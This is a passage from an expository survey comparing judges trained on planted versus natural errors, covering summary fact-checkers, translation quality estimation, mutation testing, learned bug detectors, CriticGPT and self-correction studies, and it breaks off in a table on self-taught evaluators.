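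The FactCC paper tested its judge on natural errors using 503 labelled sentences from the output of ten summarisers. FactCC scored 74% on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of consistent sentences a judge passes and the share of inconsistent ones it flags, so guessing scores 50%. The same network scored only 52% when trained on either MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, or FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. In this test, training on errors planted in the right kind of text worked better than training on existing labels for related tasks.

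FactCC would still be a weak tool in practice. Only 62 of the 503 sentences were inconsistent, and its F1 was 0.51. These figures imply that it found about 36 of the errors and raised about 43 false alarms.

In one of the articles, the publicist Angela Moore said that B.B. King was back home, resting and enjoying time with his grandchildren. A summariser wrote that Angela Moore was back home resting with "his grandchildren". A version of FactCC that also highlights suspect words caught this error. Most of FactCC's mistakes involved commonsense errors by the summarisers, which people spot easily but are hard to express as an editing rule.

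### Two news datasets with different errors

Goyal and Durrett (2021) compared planted and natural errors directly in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, using two news datasets. In XSum, the first sentence of a BBC article serves as the summary of the rest. That sentence often contains facts the rest doesn't mention, so a system trained on XSum learns to add facts of its own. CNN/DailyMail has human-written summaries that stay close to the article.

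They hand-labelled 100 XSum summaries from one system, BART, and 50 CNN/DailyMail summaries from the ten systems in FactCC's test set. They sorted the errors by what was wrong (a name or number, an event, another noun phrase, or something else) and by whether the summariser had mixed up facts from the article or invented new ones.

On XSum, 60% of the errors were invented content. On CNN/DailyMail, only 14% of summaries had errors, and most of these errors occurred when the system garbled events while compressing or merging sentences. One summary described two boys as being in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there.

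Goyal and Durrett labelled two synthetic sets in the same way. One used FactCC's edits. The other used the tenth-best output of a paraphrasing model, on the theory that a model's less likely paraphrases contain the kinds of mistakes models make. Neither set had the natural mix of errors. In the FactCC set, almost all the garbled events came from swapped pronouns.

They then trained three detectors on each kind of data. The best, DAE, breaks a summary into grammatical links between pairs of words and checks each link against the article. If a summary says that someone was arrested during seven games, DAE should accept the link between "seven" and "games" but reject a link that makes "games" the thing arrested. DAE rejects the whole summary if any link is unsupported. The table gives DAE's balanced accuracy, except that 55.9 is the best result from any of the three detectors.

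| Training data | CNN/DailyMail, planted errors | CNN/DailyMail, natural errors | XSum, planted errors | XSum, natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC's edits | 95.4 | 76.7 | 94.3 | 51.2 |
| Unlikely paraphrases | 97.3 | 72.1 | 97.1 | 53.0 |
| Human labels on XSum | – | 55.9 | – | 78.7 |

Accuracy on planted errors did not predict accuracy on natural ones. It was about 95% on both news sources, while accuracy on natural errors was 77% on one and close to chance on the other. Accuracy on planted errors was also a poor basis for deciding when to stop training, because it rose steadily while accuracy on natural errors fluctuated. Both research groups used a hand-labelled set of real summaries to choose the final version of their detectors, so even the "synthetic" results for CNN/DailyMail relied on some natural errors.

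On XSum, detectors trained on 2,000 human-labelled summaries did far better than those trained on roughly 40,000 to 50,000 synthetic ones. Part of the advantage came from annotators highlighting the wrong words. A detector that learned only whether each whole summary was right or wrong scored 65.6. But the rule-based edits also come with exact error locations, so missing locations can't explain why they failed.

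Natural training data can also fail to transfer. On CNN/DailyMail, a detector trained on human-labelled natural errors in summaries of BBC articles (XSum) scored 55.9, while one trained on artificial edits of CNN and Daily Mail text scored 76.7. The different error types are the obvious explanation, but the labelling rules may have contributed. The XSum labels count a summary as wrong if annotators highlighted even one word as unsupported, and a different group labelled the CNN/DailyMail summaries.

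Changing the summariser mattered much less than changing the news source. For each of four XSum systems, Goyal and Durrett trained DAE with and without labelled summaries from that system. Leaving those summaries out changed accuracy by less than three points, and accuracy rose for three of the four systems. All four systems had been trained on the same summaries, so they probably made similar mistakes.

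### Correcting errors

A corrector has to find an error and work out the right wording. In *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models*, Cao, Dong and colleagues (2020) trained BART to undo swapped names, numbers, dates and pronouns in CNN/DailyMail summaries. They corrupted 30% of the training summaries to match an estimate of the natural error rate.

| | Planted errors | Natural errors |
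|---|---|---|
| Faulty summaries the corrector changed | 95% | 31% (19 of 62) |
| Faulty summaries it repaired | 62% | 18% (11 of 62) |
| Good summaries it changed | 26% | 9% (39 of 441) |

The true gap in repair rates is probably wider than 62% versus 18%. A repair of a planted error counted only if it restored the original summary word for word, while a person judged the repairs of natural errors and accepted any consistent result.

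Most of the loss came from the 43 of 62 faulty summaries that the corrector left unchanged. It also changed fewer good summaries than in the synthetic test. The good summaries in that test were written by people, who reword more freely than automatic summarisers of that period did, which may have given the corrector more to change.

One failed repair shows why training on swaps prepares a corrector poorly for errors that merge sentences. An article about an attack reported 147 dead, including 142 students, and 19 people in critical condition. The summary merged these into "147 people, including 142 students, are in critical condition". The corrector changed 147 to 19, which would have fixed a swapped number but here produced "19 people, including 142 students, are in critical condition".

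### More natural corruptions

The Falsesum generator of Utama and colleagues produces this kind of mix-up on purpose. Its language model fills gaps in a summary using a shuffled list of phrases about who did what to whom in the article. The list includes the correct phrases during training but omits them when the generator makes corruptions, so the model has to pick something plausible but wrong. In one example, "Two Pennsylvania judges plead guilty to federal fraud charges" became "Many of the children face federal fraud charges". A second setting also removes the correct phrases during training, which teaches the model to invent details.

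Utama and colleagues added 100,000 examples from either Falsesum or FactCC's data to the same training set and tested the resulting detectors on four collections of real summaries. The detector trained with Falsesum averaged 74.2, and the one trained with FactCC's data averaged 69.0. Falsesum's advantage was almost ten points on FactCC's own test summaries but less than two on another collection, QAGS.

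Mix-ups accounted for most of the improvement. Without them, Falsesum's average fell to 69.1, about the same as for FactCC's data. Without the inventions, it fell only to 72.0. This fits Goyal and Durrett's counts, because most of the test summaries came from systems trained on CNN/DailyMail, where inventions are rare. But the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the error types. In a hand check, the generator had followed the instruction to invent in only 65% of cases, so the "inventions" included some mix-ups.

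Falsesum also helped with summaries that copy nearly all their words from the article. These summaries can still be false when they merge parts of the article into one sentence. The detector trained on FactCC's data labeled almost all of them consistent and scored close to 50%.

### Training cases composed by language models

By 2024, language models could write whole training cases. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) changed the article instead of the summary. The researchers split a claim into single facts and, for each fact, had GPT-4 write two sentences that support it only when read together. GPT-4 then wrote one document containing all the sentences and another with one of them missing.

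For example, one claim is that over 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which has a capacity of 3,000. According to the supporting document, the stadium originally held 1,500 people and a renovation doubled its capacity. Without the renovation detail, the document no longer supports the claim. The same claim appears with both labels, so a judge can't succeed by recognising odd-looking claims, which is the shortcut that the hidden-source test detects.

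In a second method, GPT-4 summarised passages of real news articles. Tang and colleagues then deleted sentences from each passage one at a time, and GPT-4 checked whether the remaining text still supported the summary. The two methods produced 14,000 examples. The team added 21,000 from ANLI, a set of difficult inference problems, and trained a 770-million-parameter Flan-T5 model on the combined set.

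MiniCheck tests its fact-checking models on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines ten human-labelled datasets, most of which contain claims written by language models. LLM-AggreFact leaves out two well-known benchmarks, HaluEval and SummEdits, because their errors were inserted deliberately and looked unnatural.

| Training data | XSum | Average of ten datasets |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI only | 59.4 | 59.9 |
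| ANLI and generated documents | 70.6 | 71.5 |
| ANLI and cut-down news articles | 68.6 | 72.7 |
| All three | 74.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4, for comparison | 76.5 | 75.3 |

The synthetic examples added about 15 points both on XSum and on average. Detectors trained on FactCC's edits had performed close to chance on XSum, although on a different sample of summaries. MiniCheck also nearly matched GPT-4, and checking the 13,000 test claims cost 24 cents with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

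Some of this success may be GPT-4's judgement passed on to a smaller model, because GPT-4 helped produce the labels by checking whether facts still held. When three of the researchers reviewed 80 examples and settled their disagreements, the automatic labels matched their verdicts only about 79% of the time.

In *FactCG*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps in MiniCheck's data by counting how many connected facts a reader must combine to verify each claim. A single fact was enough for 71% of the claims GPT-4 wrote from news articles, but for only 43% to 51% of real model-written claims, depending on the task. They then generated claims that need three or four facts, and corrupted the document by removing one of the links between those facts.

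Adding these claims, along with others from multi-step question-answering datasets, raised the average score on eleven datasets by 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the network. The best version reached 77.2. Lei and colleagues tuned the decision threshold for each dataset on labelled examples, so their scores depend on some natural data and aren't comparable with the 74.7 above.

They also tested the judges on real Wikipedia claims that need several sentences of evidence. They deleted sentences to make the evidence incomplete, then counted how often a judge that had accepted the claim changed its verdict. The MiniCheck models changed their verdict on 34% to 38% of the claims they had accepted, and the FactCG models on 45% to 54%. The MiniCheck models were trained largely on this kind of deletion, yet they usually kept accepting a claim after its evidence became incomplete.

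The gap between planted and natural errors appears again when researchers specialise these judges. *FISCAL* (2025) retrained a seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck on synthetic financial claims. Accuracy rose by 15 points on synthetic claims of the same kind (71.7 to 86.7) but by only 4 on Fin-Fact, a separate financial benchmark (58.6 to 62.6). *InFi-Check* (2026) uses the same pipeline to build its training set and its manually verified benchmark. Manual checks make the benchmark's labels more reliable, but its errors are still synthetic, so a high score doesn't show whether the judge can detect natural ones.

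### The state of summary checking in late 2026

The current leaders on LLM-AggreFact are general "decision models", which answer closed questions with a probability. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) lists the best published average as 79.45 in mid-November 2026, with the top five within about a point. MiniCheck's 2024 model averages 75.5 on the same eleven datasets, even with tuned thresholds. Hobbs and Hinson sell their own system, which combines three commercial models and scored 79.51, level with the leader.

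Specialised training on synthetic errors still works well in some cases. On the benchmark's CNN/DailyMail summaries, a FactCG model scored 70.1, while the six published systems with the highest overall averages scored between 63.9 and 67.8. Only 57 of these summaries are unsupported, so a difference of a few points could be luck. One of the three commercial models caught 21 of the 57 on its own, and the combined system caught 33.

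When errors are rare, balanced accuracy also overstates how well these judges perform. In RAGTruth, the largest of the eleven datasets, 1,269 of 16,371 claims are unsupported. The combined system catches 91% of them and wrongly rejects 15% of the supported claims. It therefore flags about 1,150 claims correctly and about 2,280 wrongly, so only one flag in three is correct.

### Translation

Human labels of translation quality are also scarce and cover few language pairs, but human translations are plentiful. A quality estimation model reads a sentence and its machine translation, without a human translation for reference, and either scores the machine translation or marks each word as good or bad. One common method uses a language model to replace some words in a human translation and labels each replaced word as bad. The quality estimation model trains first on these examples and then on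 the small set of human labels, much as RankIQA does with images.

This recipe has two weaknesses. A human translation with a few changed words doesn't read like machine output, and a replacement may be a good synonym. *Alleviating Distribution Shift in Synthetic Data for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (Geng et al., 2025) addresses both. A translation model generates the faulty translations, so they contain the kinds of errors such models make. A different model labels the errors, because a translation model can't reliably evaluate its own output. The human translation guides both steps. The method then joins neighbouring bad words into a phrase, since human annotators mark phrases. Geng and colleagues report better results than CometKiwi, a leading quality estimation model, both with and without human labels in training.

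Researchers also use planted errors to compare translation metrics. DEMETR, a 2022 test set, pairs English translations with copies altered in one of 35 ways, to test whether a metric scores the unchanged version higher. Learned metrics did much better on it than metrics such as BLEU, which count matching words. Learned metrics also agree better with human ratings of real translations. But the gap between the two types of metric is wide, so this result doesn't show that DEMETR can identify the better of two good learned metrics.

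ACES, from the same year, covers 68 kinds of error across 146 language pairs and found that no metric was best throughout. Any overall ranking of metrics on ACES therefore depends on how much weight each kind of error gets, and the right weights depend on which errors the translation system makes.

### What surveys of error types can show

Counting errors by type can help a designer see that synthetic corruptions miss some kinds of error. Goyal and Durrett's counts are consistent with the failure of FactCC's edits on XSum, where most errors were invented details that swapping in names from the article can't imitate.

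But the counts depend heavily on who makes them. Cao and colleagues inspected 100 summaries from the collection behind FactCC's test and found that wrong names, numbers, dates and pronouns were the most common errors. Goyal and Durrett sampled the same collection and found mostly garbled events. The same error can fit both descriptions. The summary in which Angela Moore is sent home to rest has either the wrong name or the right event with the wrong person in it. When Goyal and Durrett each labelled the same 50 summaries, they agreed on which words were wrong 74% of the time, and on the type of error in 84% of the cases where they had marked the same words.

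The samples are also small. If 14% of summaries contain errors, a sample of 50 would include about seven faulty ones, which is too few to estimate how common each type of error is.

Surveys of errors also go out of date. *Neural Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues, 2019) found factual errors in 60 of 200 summaries. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 leaderboard on which the newest models from four leading companies had error rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. Errors are still common, but a breakdown of error types from 2019 or 2021 is poor evidence of the types these models make. Tang and colleagues gave this as a reason not to build training data around a fixed list of error types.

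A survey also doesn't show which corruptions will train the best judge. Lei and colleagues counted reasoning steps only in supported claims, because an unsupported claim may have no chain of evidence to count. Their survey therefore described no errors, yet it led to better training data. Their training data also had a different mix of claims from the one they had found. About three quarters or more of the real claims needed only one or two facts, but among the claims they generated from documents, those that needed three or four worked best for training.

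## Inserted bugs and corrupted reasoning steps

Software engineers have planted errors in programs since the 1970s, mostly to grade tests. A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and checks the outputs, so it is a judge of code. Engineers don't know which faults a program already has, so they can't directly measure what share of them their tests would catch. Instead, they can plant faults and count how many the tests catch.

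### Mutation testing

In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small edit such as a different operator, a changed constant or a deleted statement. The mutation score is the percentage of mutants that the tests catch.

*Lecture 2*, a set of class notes on mutation testing, gives the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. The function returns a if a < b and b otherwise.

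| Version | min(1, 2) | min(2, 1) | min(2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Mutant 1: "a < b" becomes "a > b" | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mutant 2: always return b | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Mutant 3: "a < b" becomes "a <= b" | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A test suite that checks only whether min(2, 1) equals 1 catches mutant 1 but misses the others. Adding a check of min(1, 2) catches mutant 2 as well. No test can catch mutant 3, because it takes a different branch from the original only when a equals b, and both branches then return the same number. Equivalent mutants like this one resemble the mildly sharpened pictures in KADID-10k, because in both cases the edit did no damage but is labeled as damage.

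*What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021) sets out the two assumptions that connect mutants to real faults. The competent programmer hypothesis holds that programmers write code that is close to correct, so small edits resemble their mistakes. The coupling hypothesis holds that complex faults are coupled to sets of simple ones, meaning that any test that detects all the simple faults in a set also detects the complex fault. If most real faults are coupled to mutants, tests that catch the mutants will also catch most real faults, even if the mutants don't resemble them.

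### Do mutants predict real faults?

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 faults that developers had fixed in five open-source Java programs. For each fault, they compared the test suite with and without each test that developers had written to expose it. The suite with the extra test catches one more real fault, so it should also catch more mutants if mutants are a good substitute.

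The mutation score rose in 362 of 480 comparisons (75%), partly because a new test often runs lines of code that no earlier test ran, and so catches mutants anywhere on those lines. When the new test ran new lines, the score rose in 94% of comparisons, by 28 mutants on average. When it ran none, the score rose in only 59%, by an average of two mutants.

Seventy-three percent of the faults were coupled to at least one mutant. Just and colleagues examined the other 95 by hand and concluded that stronger or additional editing rules could have covered 32 of them. They saw no suitable rule for the remaining 63. In 37 of those, the programmer had used a wrong or oversimplified algorithm, and the fix was to rewrite it. In another, a developer of a mathematics library had called a method that returns a percentage instead of the one that returns a cumulative percentage. A tool could imitate that mistake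 only by swapping every method for every other, which would produce far too many mutants.

They also used test-writing programs to generate 35,141 suites. For 194 faults, some of these suites caught the fault and others missed it. For 182 of those faults, the suites that caught the fault had significantly higher mutation scores, even when the comparison included only mutants in code that both suites ran.

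Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that this analysis ignored how many tests each suite contained. Larger suites catch more mutants and more real faults simply because they have more tests. They drew random suites for 299 faults, 231 from Just and colleagues' collection and 68 from C programs. The correlation between mutation score and catching the real fault was mostly between 0.35 and 0.75 when the suites varied in size, but fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20 among suites of equal size.

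Those low figures may understate how useful mutants are. Suites of equal size tend to have similar mutation scores, and a narrow range of scores lowers any correlation. Papadakis and colleagues therefore also compared the 10% of suites with the highest mutation scores against random suites of the same size. Where the difference was statistically significant, the top suites were on average 11 percentage points more likely to catch the fault for the Java programs and 46 points more likely for the C programs. They found no significant improvement for 93 of the Java faults and 9 of the C faults. A very high mutation score is therefore good evidence that a suite will catch real faults, but a moderate difference between two scores is weak evidence that one suite is better than the other.

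Their explanation for the weak correlation applies to any benchmark made of corruptions. The tools usually produced a good imitation of the real fault, but it was averaged with many irrelevant edits. They measured how similarly each mutant and the real fault behaved across the tests, on a scale from 0 to 1. For half of the faults, the most similar mutant scored at least 0.9, but only about 1% of all mutants scored above 0.5.

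Mutation scores may be more useful for comparing sources of tests than for comparing individual suites. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) repeats this kind of analysis for suites written by language models. Among suites from a single model, mutation score correlated only weakly with catching real bugs. Between models, with three tests per suite, a model's average mutation score correlated at 0.70 with its bug detection. With a normalised score, the correlation was only 0.35 and not statistically significant, so the result depends on how the score is computed.

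Researchers still use mutants as a stand-in for real faults. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) does so, but warns that the standard edits may include too many simple arithmetic and logic bugs and too few faults in algorithms and data structures. This matches the gap Just and colleagues found in 2014.

### Detectors trained on planted bugs

Unlike a test suite, a learned bug detector reads code without running it, and the corruptions supply its training labels. BugLab, the detector that Allamanis and colleagues trained, must find the faulty spot in a function and choose the right repair. They tested it on 761,445 functions from packages it had not seen in training, with a random bug inserted in nine in ten of the functions. For natural bugs, they searched the histories of Python packages and manually selected 2,374 small mistakes that developers had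 fixed.

The table shows how often each detector got both the place and the repair right, for two kinds of neural network.

| Bugs used in training | Graph network, planted (%) | Graph network, real (%) | Transformer, planted (%) | Transformer, real (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of random bugs | 62.4 | 20.0 | 51.0 | 16.8 |
| Fresh random bugs throughout | 69.4 | 21.2 | 63.9 | 20.6 |
| Bugs chosen by a second model to be hard | 69.6 | 24.2 | 64.0 | 24.0 |
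| The same, plus harmless rewrites of the code | 70.3 | 26.4 | 65.3 | 23.2 |

All eight detectors did about three times as well on planted bugs as on real ones, so scores on planted bugs are useless as estimates of scores on real bugs. The detectors ranked in a similar order on both, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.90, but small differences on planted bugs did not predict the differences on real ones. For example, choosing hard bugs instead of random ones added 0.2 points or less on planted bugs but 3.0 to 3.4 points on real ones.

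Real bugs must be harder to locate than planted bugs of the same type, because the mix of bug types doesn't explain the fall in accuracy. The best graph network located 85% of planted variable mix-ups but 35% of real ones, and its accuracy fell on every other type too. If I weight its accuracy on each type of planted bug by how common that type is among the real bugs, it should have located about 83% of the real bugs, but it located 33.5%. Allamanis and colleagues suspect that developers catch most such mistakes when they first run their code, so the mistakes that reach a project's history are the ones that were hard to notice.

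Training a second model to choose hard bugs partly addresses this, but hard bugs aren't always realistic. Swapped arguments made up 24% of the chosen bugs and 12% of the real ones, while wrong numbers or truth values made up 12% of the chosen bugs and 4% of the real ones. Some of the chosen "bugs" were equivalent mutants, which are changes that don't affect what the program does. For example, Python's text search returns −1 when it finds nothing, and never anything lower, so changing "equals −1" to "at most −1" has no effect.

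The detectors raised too many false alarms. When the researchers gave the best graph network the repaired versions of the real bugs, it correctly reported no bug in only 33% of them. They then ran it on popular Python packages and examined 1,000 of its warnings. Only 19 were real bugs. Most false alarms concerned numbers and truth values for which several choices would be fine, such as how often a program should retry a network request.

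### A second stage with real bugs

He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, changed the test data in two steps to see why a detector trained on planted bugs does worse on real code. They trained a detector of variable mix-ups on equal numbers of correct functions and functions with planted bugs, and it was nearly perfect on similar test data. When they replaced the planted bugs with real ones, recall fell by 56 percentage points and precision by only 7. When they then added a realistic amount of correct code, precision fell to 3%. The detector missed bugs because the real ones were unfamiliar, and most of its false alarms came from the higher proportion of correct code.

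They address this by training the detector in two stages. It first learns from about 150,000 planted bugs and as many good functions. It then trains on a few hundred real bugs mixed with tens of thousands of good functions from the same projects, or with over a hundred thousand good functions when the bugs are variable mix-ups. They compared this with four alternatives, testing all of them on real bugs at a realistic base rate.

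| Training | Variable mix-ups, precision (%) | Variable mix-ups, recall (%) | Wrong operators, precision (%) | Wrong operators, recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs only | 3.4 | 35.4 | 9.7 | 49.1 |
| Real bugs only | 0 | 0 | 47.7 | 25.9 |
| Both mixed in one stage | 5.7 | 24.1 | 13.0 | 41.6 |
| Two stages, planted bugs in both | 35.6 | 6.3 | 26.9 | 5.9 |
| Two stages, real bugs in the second | 64.8 | 13.7 | 52.3 | 44.0 |

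The fourth row isolates the effect of the base rate. Both stages use planted bugs, but the second has them in realistic proportions, and the detector's precision rises while its recall falls to about 6%. Replacing the second-stage bugs with real ones then raises both figures. Real bugs alone aren't enough for variable mix-ups, because a detector trained only on 626 real examples never reports a bug. Mixing everything together also fails, probably because the planted bugs far outnumber the real ones.

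The second stage improves precision for both bug types but lowers recall, slightly for wrong operators and sharply for variable mix-ups. By my calculation from these percentages, a detector trained only on planted bugs finds 241 of the 491 real wrong-operator bugs and raises about 2,250 false alarms, while the two-stage version finds 216 and raises about 200. For variable mix-ups, the second stage reduces false alarms from about 3,350 to 25, but it also reduces the number of bugs found from 119 to 46 out of 336.

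As He and colleagues added real bugs to the second stage, recall first fell. It began to rise only after they had used roughly 16% to 32% of the real training data, or 100 to 300 bugs.

They also tried BugLab's hard bugs in the first stage, using BugLab's graph network. For wrong operators, recall after the second stage was 32% with hard bugs and 12% with random ones. For variable mix-ups, it was about 1% with either. Better corruptions can make the real data more useful, but not for every type of bug.

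He and his colleagues ran their detectors on code from projects they hadn't used in training and checked 100 warnings of each type. Half of the warnings about variable mix-ups identified real bugs, and another 10 were useful warnings about code quality. Only six of the warnings about operators identified bugs, but 80 concerned poor style that the detector had learned to flag from the real training data. For swapped arguments, 80 of the 100 warnings were false. Most of these were about functions that existed only in the project being checked, and real training data doesn't help much with code unlike anything in it.

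### CriticGPT

The strongest evidence in favour of training on planted errors comes from OpenAI's CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues trained on hand-inserted bugs. It writes comments on specific lines of code that explain what is wrong with them.

After inserting a bug, the contractor ranked four critiques of the altered code: three written by language models and the contractor's own description of the bug. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, knowing the bug made it easy for contractors to tell whether a critique had caught it. McAleese and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. A smaller part of the data came from unaltered answers.

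The critic was much better than people at finding inserted bugs. Contractors preferred model-written critiques of code with these bugs to human ones more than 80% of the time. The researchers roughly extrapolated that matching the critic's performance without the new training data would have taken about 30 times as much pretraining compute.

For natural bugs, McAleese and colleagues used code that ChatGPT had written and a human rater had marked down for a clear fault. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons, and to ChatGPT's in 63% as well, a smaller lead than on inserted bugs. These preferences don't directly measure how well the critiques found bugs, and the researchers warn that style affects such ratings.

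The version of CriticGPT trained only with reinforcement learning was clearly better than ordinary ChatGPT on inserted bugs, but it could be less thorough on natural ones. It had learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. The comparison is partly unfair because ChatGPT had received more training. CriticGPT found more natural bugs and made fewer false claims than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training.

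McAleese and colleagues recovered the lost thoroughness with a search procedure. It repeatedly makes the critic quote another piece of the code and comment on it, which produces 28 candidate critiques. It then picks the one with the highest value of

$$r + b\,n$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $n$ is the number of passages the critique comments on, and $b$ is a bonus for each one. A larger bonus produces longer critiques. The settings they tried gave averages of two to five comments, and the main results use four.

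Longer critiques catch more bugs, but they also contain more nitpicks and more claims about bugs that don't exist. CriticGPT made fewer of these false claims than ChatGPT, but many more than people did. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT. They made fewer false claims than it did, but more than people working alone. The researchers don't know which balance between thoroughness and false claims would be best for training a model like ChatGPT, because finding out would have required a separate training run for each balance.

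In a separate experiment closer to the failures that people miss, McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. Most of these answers weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, a person who reviewed the answer with the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When people re-rated answers rated flawless without seeing a critique, they gave such low ratings 6% of the time. The critic seems to find natural failures outside its training domain, though the comparison somewhat exaggerates this ability because the critique could have influenced the reviewer.

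Critiques from an early version of the critic, without the search procedure, did not significantly help contractors judge harder code. For competition problems, the researchers generated many solutions until they had one that passed the tests and one that failed, then asked contractors to tell them apart.

### Why the planted bugs worked here

Only one possible explanation for CriticGPT's success has experimental support. When McAleese and colleagues trained the critic only on critiques of code without inserted bugs, it did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs, as judged by GPT-4 rather than people. They suspect label quality is the reason. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, but agreed much more when they had a description of a known bug. If so, the inserted bugs helped because people could grade critiques of them reliably, even though they weren't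 typical of ChatGPT's bugs.

Skilled editors probably contributed too. The contractors reported a median of five years' Python experience, and they had to write bugs that an existing critic sometimes missed. This requirement kept the bugs from being too easy, as BugLab's random bugs were. CriticGPT's planted bugs were more severe than the natural ones and harder for people to find. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) similarly found that automatic mutants behaved much like real faults, while faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect. A judge trained on hard bugs and used on easier ones has an advantage over one trained on easy bugs and used on harder ones. That advantage may be smaller in real use, where nobody has noticed the bugs yet.

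The contractors also edited answers that ChatGPT had written, so the surrounding code was typical of what the critic would review. Their edits left few obvious traces, and small models did poorly when the researchers trained them to detect tampered code.

Finally, CriticGPT started as a strong model. Ordinary ChatGPT, with no training on planted bugs, already caught more of them than the contractors did. CriticGPT's training had to turn existing knowledge of code into useful comments, whereas BugLab's detectors learned about bugs almost entirely from the corruptions. Vision-language judges of photographs had a similar advantage over older networks. Nobody can say how much each of these features contributed until the same training is tried on a weak model and with machine-made bugs.

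McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert subtle bugs, in the hope that these would look more like a model's own mistakes. *BugPilot* (2025) instead has a coding agent add a feature to a project and keeps the cases where the agent unintentionally breaks existing tests. These bugs are natural failures of the agent, and the failing tests label them. The method can only collect bugs that some test catches.

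### Errors planted in reasoning

A model that solves problems step by step could also judge its own work by noticing and correcting wrong steps. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to teach models to do this using planted errors. They tested three small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) on multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles.

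The researchers inserted one to four errors into a fifth of the training solutions. For example, one solution contains the step 9872 + 86380 = 96252. In the corrupted version, the sum is 106252, followed by a statement that this was a mistake and then the correct step. They trained each model to produce the statement and the correction but not the error. They trained a second copy of each model only on correct solutions.

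The training improved accuracy on multiplication by less than 5 percentage points. On Sudoku, two of the models gained about 10 points and the third gained nothing.

To find out why, Wu and colleagues cut flawed solutions off just after the first error and had the model continue. Some of the errors were planted. The others were natural mistakes made by a near-identical model, the copy trained only on correct solutions.

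| Model and task | Planted errors (%) | Natural errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication: noticed | 100 | 78 |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication: corrected | 99 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku: noticed | 94 | 8 |
| Gemma 3, multiplication: noticed | 83 | 20 |

The models had learned to correct planted errors, but this didn't carry over to natural ones. Even when a model noticed a natural error, it often wrote the same wrong step again. Changing the randomness of the outputs or putting more weight on the corrections in training made little difference.

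The planted errors in this case were realistic. Wu and colleagues designed them after studying what such models get wrong. They took 100 natural multiplication errors from each model and generated 10,000 planted errors at the same point in each solution. These included the exact natural error in at least 95% of cases. For Qwen2.5, the most relevant wrong answer often made up more than 15% of the planted errors.

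Planted and natural errors occur in different places. Planted errors fall at random, so most are in sums that the model can do, and it can detect them by comparing the written answer with its own. Natural errors fall where the model's own calculation goes wrong. If its best answer to 9872 + 86380 is the incorrect 106252, it gets the same result when it checks that step, so the step appears correct. Wu and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind and describe natural errors as dependent on context. Qwen2.5 detected only 8% of natural errors in Sudoku, where checking a move is easy. This counts against a simpler explanation they considered first, that checking a sum is as hard as doing it.

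This failure differs from those in summaries and photographs because matching the types, frequencies and even the exact wording of natural errors doesn't prevent it. A designer would also have to match the errors to the model's weak spots, which in practice means collecting the model's own mistakes. Wu and colleagues argue that this is why reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, has been better at teaching self-correction. They didn't use reinforcement learning to train any models on these tasks, so the comparison relies on other researchers' results. Their models were also very small, and a more capable model might notice its own errors more often.

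The problem should be smaller when one model checks another, since the two won't necessarily fail on the same calculations. CriticGPT caught many naturally occurring bugs in ChatGPT's code. But a judge from the same family as the model it checks, or trained on the same data, may share many of its weaknesses, and planted errors won't reveal them.

Researchers can look for this gap in judges that check each step of a solution by comparing their scores on PRMBench, which contains planted errors, and ProcessBench, which contains mistakes that models made while solving problems. A judge that does well only on PRMBench may be noticing that planted steps don't fit the rest of the solution. The scores alone can't show this, because the benchmarks also differ in their problems and scoring. A cleaner test would take one model's natural errors, plant the same wrong steps in solutions where that model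 got the step right, and compare how often the judge catches the natural and planted errors.

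## Injected and natural errors for LLM judges and reward models

A judge that evaluates answers to all kinds of questions may have to compare two recipes, two proofs or two refusals, so it has no fixed list of errors to look for. To make training pairs for it cheaply, a designer needs a way to make a good answer to any question worse.

### Good answers to a different question

In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) produced poor answers by changing the question instead of damaging a good answer. A language model answered a user's question, then wrote a closely related question and answered that one well. If the user asked how to boil eggs, the second answer might explain how to poach them. That answer is fluent and may be entirely true, but it is a poor reply to the original question.

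Wang and colleagues made pairs like this for about 20,000 questions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. A model then wrote 15 reasoned verdicts on each pair. They kept one verdict that chose the right answer and discarded pairs that had none. They then trained the judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, on the remaining verdicts. They repeated this for five rounds, and from the second round on, the judge wrote its own training verdicts.

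| Test | Before training (%) | After five rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, overall | 75.4 | 88.3 |
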